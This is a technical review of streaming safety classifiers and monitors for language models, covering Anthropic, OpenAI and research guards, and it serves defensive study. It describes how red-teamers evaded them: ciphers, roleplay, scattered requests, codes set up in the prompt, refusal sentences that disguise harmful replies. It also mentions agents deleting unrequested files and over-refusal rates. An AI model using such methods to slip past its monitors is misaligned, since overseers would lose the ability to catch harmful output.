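Lenin and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the guard on these pairs, then averaged each parameter of the copy with the matching parameter of the original. The averaging was needed because fine-tuning alone made the guard worse. In an earlier round, the original had a macro F1 (the average F1 for harmful replies across six public test sets) of 72.8%, and the fine-tuned copy had 69.1%. Training a new guard on all the data together gave 70.7%. The fine-tuned copy had learned to read the reply, but its scores for safe and unsafe text had moved closer together, so no single threshold separated them well. Averaging kept much of the correction and moved the scores apart again.

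The released guard has 0.8 billion parameters and a macro F1 of 83.6%, compared with 72.8% for the first version. False alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest improvements came on the two test sets where safe replies to alarming requests are most common, as one would expect if the guard now relies less on the request. Its developers chose the stopping thresholds on the same six test sets, but the score was 83.3% when they chose them on one half of each set and tested on the other. Both scores may still be too high because errors on those test sets also guided the corrective data, although the developers screened out copies and near-copies of the test replies.

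Macro F1 measures whether the guard ever fires, not whether it fires at the right time. Averaging lost some of the improvement in timing from the corrective training. In a separate early comparison, with a different corrective copy, the averaged guard caught 47.6% of the onsets in the matched-pair test and had a macro F1 of 81.0%, while that copy alone caught 72.6% and had a macro F1 of 76.3%. Lenin and colleagues suggest that developers could give the corrective copy more weight in the average if their product needs early stops more than overall accuracy.

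### Refusals that hide harm

A guard may also learn to treat refusal wording in a reply as a sign of safety, even when harmful instructions follow, because most refusals in training data are safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two widely used training datasets. All 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in one dataset, WildGuardMix, were labelled safe, and only 114 of 19,750 refusals in the other were labelled harmful.

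They then tested nine guards that read finished replies by adding a refusal sentence to harmful replies and leaving the rest of each reply unchanged. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, was the most easily misled. It caught 67.4% of the original harmful replies in one test set, but at least one of three refusal sentences at the beginning changed its verdict to safe for 37.7% of all the harmful replies, or 56% of those it had caught. Neutral sentences changed its verdict for only 0.7%.

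Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies did much better, with rates of about 5%, close to their rates for neutral sentences. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. For Qwen3Guard-Gen, for example, the rate was 8.9% in the smallest version and 6.0% in the largest. This is a concern for streaming, where the guard may run at every token, which gives developers a strong reason to choose a small one.

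The added sentence also worked in the middle or at the end of a reply. On another test set, a refusal at the end changed WildGuard's verdict for 59.4% of the harmful replies. A streaming guard is partly protected because no later refusal can reverse its decision to stop a reply. But a refusal at the beginning can affect how the guard scores the text that follows. An earlier version of HaloGuard 2.0 had this weakness, so Lenin and colleagues trained it on replies that refuse and then comply.

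Feng and colleagues repair guards without retraining them, by finding the internal components responsible for the shortcut and switching them off. In the seven guards they tested, this meant switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. On the first test set, the average share of harmful replies that an opening refusal could disguise fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The five guards that can label refusals still recognised genuine ones almost as well as before, so the shortcut is at least partly separate from that ability.

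### When to stop the reply

Even a well-trained guard gives only a score for each token, and a rule has to turn the scores into a decision. HaloGuard 2.0 stops the reply at the first token t where

p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_(t−1) ≥ 0.70 and p_t ≥ 0.70.

Here p_t is the guard's probability that the reply so far is unsafe. One very high score is enough, which allows the guard to stop a harmful reply of only one token. Otherwise it needs two fairly high scores in a row, so a single moderate spike has no effect. Suppose the first six tokens receive these scores:

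| Token | Score | At least 0.70? | Previous score also at least 0.70? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | No | – | Continue |
| 2 | 0.50 | No | No | Continue |
| 3 | 0.72 | Yes | No | Continue |
| 4 | 0.65 | No | Yes | Continue |
| 5 | 0.71 | Yes | No | Continue |
| 6 | 0.74 | Yes | Yes | Stop |

The guard fires at the sixth token. If the third token had scored 0.975 instead of 0.72, it would have fired there.

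The Streaming Content Monitor counts harmful tokens wherever they occur. With a threshold of 0.70 and k = 2, it would stop the same reply at token 5, and with k = 3 at token 6. The difference between counting tokens anywhere and requiring them in a row matters more in long replies. Suppose 1% of the tokens in harmless text pass the threshold by chance, independently. A harmless reply of 1,000 tokens would then contain about 10 such tokens, and a rule with k = 10 would stop it slightly more than half the time. Two in a row would occur in only about 10% of such replies. Real errors often cluster, for instance around a sensitive word, so the true rate for two in a row would be higher. But a count that never resets will become less reliable as replies get longer.

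Scoring every token also takes time. On one H100, a powerful data-centre processor, HaloGuard 2.0 took 22.2 milliseconds per token for a single reply and 23.7 milliseconds to process one token from each of 64 replies at once. Handling 64 replies together cuts the processor time to 0.37 milliseconds per token, but each reply still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds. If a product held every token until the guard had scored it, a guard handling 64 replies would slow a chat model that writes 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, to about 42 tokens a second. Kavumba and colleagues measured shorter times, from 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, for the guards they compared.

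The more serious problem may be false alarms, because harmful replies are rare. Suppose *SentGuard*'s rates held for 1,000 replies with the share of harmful ones that Mishra and colleagues found. It would catch about 33 of the 37 harmful replies within two sentences, but it would also stop about 71 acceptable ones, about two-thirds of all the replies it stopped. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than a safety test, which would reduce the false alarms, but harmful replies are probably also rarer in them.

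## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers that can stop a reply while Claude is still writing it. The two systems described here mainly screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first system, from February 2025, one classifier read the request and another read the reply. The second, from January 2026, reads the request and reply together, because attackers had found ways to make a harmful reply look harmless by itself.

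### Written rules and two classifiers

The first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category in the constitution. Programs then translate these examples, reword them or rewrite them in the style of known attacks. If a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

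The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads only the reply and estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. Training reduces

L = λ · L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t),

where y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p_t for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so it penalises estimates that disagree with the label. L_next measures how well the classifier predicts the next token, and λ sets how much that counts.

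During training, p_t gradually changes from the estimate at token t to the highest estimate up to that token. This matches how the classifier works in a product, where one high estimate ends the reply and later text can't reverse the decision.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that favoured safety over convenience. Over more than 3,000 hours, 183 active participants tried to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions, and none found an attack that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. On a sample of prompts from this exercise, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past the safety training, and the output classifier stopped about three quarters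 of the rest.

Both classifiers in a later version were based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether this version stopped replies early enough. They cut each reply at the token where the output classifier fired, then used a language model to classify the part a user would have seen. It classified 117 of these fragments as harmful, or 1.17% of the 10,000 attacks. The share among replies that the output classifier stopped must be higher, because the 10,000 also include attacks that the input classifier blocked before Claude wrote anything.

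### What the 0.38% measures

The later version needed 23.7% more computation than Claude alone. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's prices and the average length of real conversations, about 19,300 tokens of input and 607 of output. They assumed the output classifier would read each finished reply once instead of running as the reply streamed.

The classifiers also made Claude refuse more often. Sources use the figure 0.38% for different things. Sharma and colleagues use it for the absolute increase in refusals on production traffic, meaning that the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than without classifiers. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 more refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement.

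*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the second generation, instead gives 0.38% as the system's refusal rate. If 0.38% was an increase and Claude alone had refused 2% of the conversations, the rate with classifiers would have been 2.38%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* again describes the figure as an increase, but one "on harmless queries". The sample came from ordinary traffic, so some of the extra refusals may have been correct.

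### Why a harmful reply can look harmless

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the first system for a week. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but in the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. The successful methods included using ciphers, roleplaying and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

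Cunningham and colleagues later identified two general weaknesses in the design. First, a user can scatter the parts of a harmful request through a longer text and have the model put them together, so that the input classifier detects nothing suspicious. Second, a user can set up a code for the reply in the request, so that the reply appears to be about something ordinary to a reader who hasn't seen the request.

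A better output classifier can't fully solve the second problem. The same words may be a harmless answer in one conversation and dangerous instructions in another, and a classifier that reads only those words must classify them the same way in both. Anthropic had trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code, but a user may be able to disguise those requests too. An output classifier can still recognise a standard encoding, such as Base64, from the reply alone.

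Disguises also make the model less useful to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise, its score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. They took the gap between the two disguised scores as a sign that attackers could find disguises that lower accuracy even less. Neither disguise used a code that depended on the request, so the test doesn't show how much such a code would lower accuracy.

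Anthropic's solution is the exchange classifier, which first reads the request alone and then reads the reply in batches of tokens alongside the request. It needed no new training method because an input classifier worked well in this role. The exchange classifier can connect a harmless-looking word in the reply with the code in the request that gives it another meaning. If it misses a request that was split into scattered pieces, it can still catch it later, because the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its reply.

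Reading the request also has a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues found that text in a request can mislead the judge as well as the model that writes the reply. An attacker facing an exchange classifier has to mislead it while keeping the request clear to Claude.

### Thirteen serious vulnerabilities against two

Anthropic paid people to attack both designs by looking for a method that would make Claude answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model scored each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model had given. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five questions answered with at least half of the unguarded model's score.

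Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a system with separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rates per thousand queries are

13 / 695 = 0.0187 and 2 / 226 = 0.0088.

The older design's rate is therefore 2.1 times as high (Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at 2.2). But the exchange classifier had only two vulnerabilities, too few to show much about the difference. If the systems were equally hard to break and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random across all 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have 3.7 on average, and two or fewer about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand queries, and the older system's rate is well within that range. These calculations may also understate the uncertainty, because they treat the vulnerabilities as independent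 and one participant may find several related methods.

The time participants needed also suggests that the exchange classifier was harder to defeat. They found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the older design, which took an average of 27 hours by their own reports. They found only one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours, though this is again a single case.

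The two systems also protected different models: the separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because the earlier experiments had found that the classifiers provided most of the protection. That is plausible, but a more capable model might be better at following requests disguised in complicated ways, or it might refuse more attacks by itself.

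The difference in model size may matter more. In the older design, a small internal model read the replies, while the exchange classifier used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers were more robust. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the larger model, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of seeing the request. The larger model also increased the computation the classifiers needed by 50%.

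### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a cascade to reduce that overhead. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm by the small classifier uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so developers can set it to flag much more than they would want to refuse.

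In the version that they tested, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one, and roughly 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is about

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

The small classifier accounts for 77% of this compute because it runs on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated larger classifier would have used a third of the original's compute even without a first stage.

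In a cascade, the second classifier checks only what the first one flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first one misses. Developers therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, but it may still miss new kinds of attack.

Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of their methods worked on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

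### A probe on Claude's own hidden states

Since the first stage made up most of the remaining cost, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. The probe is a self-check that reads hidden states Claude has already computed while writing. After token t, the basic probe estimates the probability of harm as

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b).

Here ψ_t is a long list that joins the hidden states from every layer at token t. Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The weighted sum of the entries in ψ_t, plus b, is a raw score, or logit. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns this score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

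For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A raw score can jump at a single token for no good reason. During training, the probe therefore uses the average of the last M scores,

z̄_t = (1/M) · Σ_k (W · ψ_(t−k) + b), with k running from 0 to M − 1.

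Cunningham and colleagues set M to 16. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −3, the average is about −2.3, which corresponds to a 9% probability of harm. Without averaging, the token that scored 8 would give a probability above 99.9%.

The best results came from averaging scores over windows of around 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Averaging delays recognition. With a 16-token window and a threshold of 0, if the raw scores change from −3 to 3 at the onset, the average passes the threshold only at the ninth harmful token. In the live system, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number. Its delay depends on how quickly older scores lose their influence.

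### Letting a reply count as harmless until it turns harmful

Another problem is that each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful, that text is labeled harmful in one and harmless in the other. If every token counts equally, the probe does best by giving the shared text a 50% probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is dangerous.

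Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ).

Both sums run over the positions in the exchange, starting at M, the first position with a full window. The weights add up to 1. The constant τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. All tokens count almost equally when τ is very large, and nearly all the weight falls on the highest score when τ is close to 0.

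In an exchange with three positions whose averaged scores are −4, −4 and 3, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight. The loss then depends on the label as follows.

| Label for the whole exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weights above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, low scores at the beginning and a high score at the end are correct. Equal weights would penalise the probe heavily for the two low scores, but the weighted loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the single high score is a serious mistake, because it would end the reply in a live product. The weighted loss for this mistake is about three times the loss with equal weights.

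The output classifier in the first system was trained to predict the final label from every partial output, much as forecasting guards are. The probe's training instead lets it wait for evidence, which should prevent some early false alarms but gives it less chance to flag harmful content before it starts. Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure recognition delay. They tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they acknowledge may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

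By that measure, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the best probe, which used all layers. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. Removing the averaging, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe worse.

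Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers, although Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixing proportions on the same data they used for testing. The two classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than with the probe's scores. A check on the model's internal states and a check on its text therefore tend to miss different attacks.

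Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate Claude's hidden states than its final output. That may be true, but Chua and colleagues found that in smaller open models, some ways of disguising a harmful request weakened the harm signal in the hidden states at the end of the request. The signal then reappeared in the reply.

### The final system and its false alarms

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange as Claude writes. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

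z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.25, so a confident classifier can outweigh the probe's suspicion.

Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored traffic without affecting what users saw. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, so in live use it would refuse about 500 per million.

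| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Production traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

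The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that running it on Claude Opus 4's traffic would add roughly 1% to the computation.

Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the improvement looks much smaller in the table. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the fall to 0.050% is about 32%. The two systems in between refused even less. The 0.38% also came from a different set of rules and measured an increase over Claude's own refusals, while the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the new system flagged. Some of that flagged traffic may have been harmful. Mistaken flags are likely to affect mostly people who work in chemistry or biology, since the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

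Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. They had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts later did, so the final system may have one too.

One vulnerability is too few to show that the final system is safer than the two before it. The evidence is better for reading request and reply together. The three systems that do this had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand. If they were no harder to break than the older design, chance would produce a result this favourable slightly less than 5% of the time. But between campaigns Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, used newer classifiers and guarded newer models.

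Later classifiers cover more subjects and can be much more intrusive. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards also covered cybersecurity. Anthropic had set them conservatively and expected them to trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of exchanges, because one session can contain many exchanges. Anthropic also offered the same model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

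### Gaps around the classifiers

During the first red-teaming programme, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Cunningham and colleagues also found that software bugs could be effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

Classifiers also protect only the traffic they run on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. The classifiers were off for 11 months, so making them more accurate would not have helped with those contractor chats.

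Anthropic has since added a self-check that runs after each reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program adds a short instruction to the conversation and Claude answers with a brief safety assessment, which includes the kind of harm, a priority for human review and whether Claude refused. The check takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

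On Claude Fable 5, this check caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which may itself be wrong. A 1% rate would be far too high for refusals, since it would interrupt about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. It is more acceptable here because the check helps Anthropic find misuse and doesn't stop the reply. Zhang and colleagues report that the check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

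### What a developer sees when a reply stops

When a classifier stops a streamed reply, the developer's program receives the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* specifies that this value arrives in an event called message_delta, so the program may already have shown the user part of the reply by then. A second field usually gives the policy area, such as biological or cyber harm, but it can be empty.

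A developer who monitors only error rates will miss these refusals because the response still counts as successful. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text. A product that has already shown that text has to clear it from the screen. Anthropic charges for the request and for the text already streamed.

The program also has to reset the conversation before it continues with the same model. It can remove or reword the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole history. Anthropic warns that refusals will otherwise continue. This is consistent with a classifier that reads each reply together with its context, because the triggering text would still be there.

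For many refusals, current documentation recommends sending the request to another Claude model, and the API can do this automatically. The result depends on whether the product streams:

- Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial reply, and the second model starts again from the request.
- With streaming, the text already sent stays in place, and the second model continues from it.

In the streaming case, the second model receives the beginning of a reply that a classifier stopped. This resembles a prefill, which can make a model less likely to refuse. Anthropic limits the risk by choosing safeguards for each model and subject according to the model's abilities. A request may go to a less capable model, and in categories with no recommended alternative, the refusal stands. Developers can choose the alternative models, but only from a list Anthropic permits.

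## OpenAI's classifiers that pause a reply

During training, OpenAI uses other models to score the content of the chat model's replies as well as whether it refused. In its finished products, classifiers monitor the chat model's hidden states and can pause a reply while a slower model checks whether the text is harmful.

### Scoring the answer in training

Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, a reasoning model trained this way, two questions that sought the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the wording was more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when asked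 the engineering version, and suggested professional standards and manufacturers' data instead.

GPT-5's training used a method called safe-completions. In a supervised stage, the model learns to reason about a written policy and then choose between a full answer, general guidance without practical detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply earns the reward

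r = h · s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has an s of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A refusal can still score well on helpfulness if it explains itself and suggests something useful. The table gives invented scores for a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
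| Full practical details | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General guidance with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, which is that a reply with a minor violation can score higher than a fully safe one if it is sufficiently more helpful. This conflicts with the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. How often such a reply scores higher depends on how severely the safety grader scores borderline cases.

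To test the method, the OpenAI team trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Each version answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and about as safe as the refusal-trained version on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Its mistakes were less severe and its safe replies were more helpful. The helpfulness scores cover only safe replies, so the two versions' averages come from somewhat different sets of prompts. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, though those models differ in many other ways.

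Intent still matters under this policy. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give somebody else. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places safe-completions in a growing body of research on training models to give safe, informative replies instead of bare refusals.

The graders read finished replies, but only during training. After training, the model must judge whether the answer it is about to give would be harmful, and a disguised request can still mislead it. OpenAI therefore runs separate checks while the model writes.

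### Holding the text while a second check decides

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, covers three models: Sol, the most capable, Terra, which costs less, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Sol and Terra have activation classifiers, which read the model's hidden states as Anthropic's probe does. They work as follows:

1. The classifier monitors the hidden states while the model writes.
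2. If these suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check decides whether the content is in fact harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks the reply. Otherwise, the text starts streaming again.

OpenAI uses this for higher-risk subjects and trains a separate classifier for each model.

With a pause instead of a hard stop, a false alarm by the first classifier makes the user wait briefly rather than lose the answer. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of harmless replies, and the second check takes two seconds and wrongly confirms the flag on 1% of the harmless replies it checks. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, three possible arrangements compare as follows.

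| What happens after a flag | Harmless replies blocked, per million | Harmless replies delayed, per million | Further tokens of a harmful reply that the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply ends at once | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The text keeps streaming during the second check | 500 | 0 | About 100 |
| The text pauses during the second check | 500 | 50,000 | 0 |

The middle row has the same low rate of blocked answers as the pause, but the user keeps reading while the second check runs. The pause is therefore most useful when the second check is slow, as it usually is when a reasoning model does the checking. The pause delays only flagged replies.

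As in Anthropic's cascade, developers can make the first classifier more sensitive because its false alarms do less harm. If it catches 95% of harmful replies and the second check confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. A single classifier with few enough false alarms to end replies by itself might catch only 80%. But the second check can mistakenly release harmful text that the first classifier had stopped.

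### A topic classifier and a reasoning model

All three models also have a two-tier monitor that scans messages in every conversation. The first tier is a fast classifier that decides whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. For Sol and Terra, it combines classifiers that read hidden states with an updated version of OpenAI's earlier topic classifiers. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the second tier. Luna has only the updated topic classifiers.

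The second tier is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to apply its safety policy. It assigns a reply to a category in a list of threats, if one applies, and blocks the reply if the risk is high. It also reviews the concerning conversations that the activation classifiers find. The first tier doesn't have to assess harm, so it can send the second tier both a student's question about viruses and a request for help with a weapon.

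The policy covers more than plainly malicious requests. For example, ordinary users can't get help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, because the same help could serve a weapons programme. Researchers whom OpenAI has vetted can get some of this help, but the monitor stays on for them too.

### What the recall figures suggest about reading the reply

OpenAI tested the whole monitor on difficult cases that experts had checked, drawn from real traffic, internal investigations and synthetic examples. The table gives the monitor's recall.

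| Subject | Prompt | Reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure probably counts a case as caught if the monitor flagged either the prompt or the reply, since it is higher than both of the other figures and so can't be their average. If all three columns cover the same cases, reading the reply as well as the prompt raised the share of biology cases caught by 7.1 percentage points, which is 58% of the cases missed by reading the prompt alone. In cybersecurity it added 5.7 points, or 23% of the misses. Compared with reading the reply alone, reading the prompt too added 5.1 points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity.

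OpenAI reports no false-alarm rate next to these figures, which makes the monitor hard to compare with Anthropic's. It says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that this can inconvenience harmless users. Those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without a false-alarm rate, readers can't tell whether the tenfold increase reflects better detection, a stricter policy or more mistakes.

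The outer checks also have slightly more unsafe replies to catch. In biology tests without the monitor, Sol avoided unsafe replies to 94.3% of the most severe requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. The share of harmless biology questions it didn't refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

### Attacks on the complete system

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The disguises that Anthropic tested on Claude lowered Claude's scores much more. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI made changes, it succeeded on none, but this result applies only to an attack that OpenAI already knew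 about.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. The institute could see the exact policy, the second-tier model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which an ordinary attacker could not. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

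### Changes in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI kept both the pause and the two-tier monitor. The main differences are the model itself and a new monitor for misaligned actions.

Without outside safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol 10.3%. OpenAI had generated these prompts to defeat earlier models, which partly explains Sol's low scores. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to make training data, so familiarity with one attacker doesn't fully explain Astra's results.

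SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, provides something close to a false-alarm rate. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the monitor, so they don't show which part of the system became stricter. OpenAI also warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

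The new monitor watches Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, for instance by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. It can pause a task, and in some products the user can review what happened and let the task continue. Unlike the pause in streaming, the monitor runs alongside the model's work and doesn't hold each action for checking. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

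*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2, released in November, for high-risk requests after finding that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had fallen. Separate classifiers are useful when this happens, as an outside test shows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused them all even without the classifiers.

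### Training a monitor on the approach to harm

OpenAI says its activation classifiers detect when a model "may be about to generate harmful content". *AERIC* (2026) presents a research monitor with the same aim, designed for conversations in which no single phrase is obviously harmful. For example, a reply might sound supportive while gradually encouraging self-harm. The monitor learns three linear scores from the chat model's hidden states.

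The hazard score estimates whether harm is about to begin. If the onset is at token o, training labels token t as positive when

0 ≤ o − t ≤ H,

where H is how far ahead the monitor should look. With an onset at token 60 and H set to 16, tokens 44 to 60 are positive. All the others are negative, including those after the harm has begun, so the score learns to detect the approach to harm instead of harm in general. The onsets come from the dataset that Li and colleagues built for their Streaming Content Monitor.

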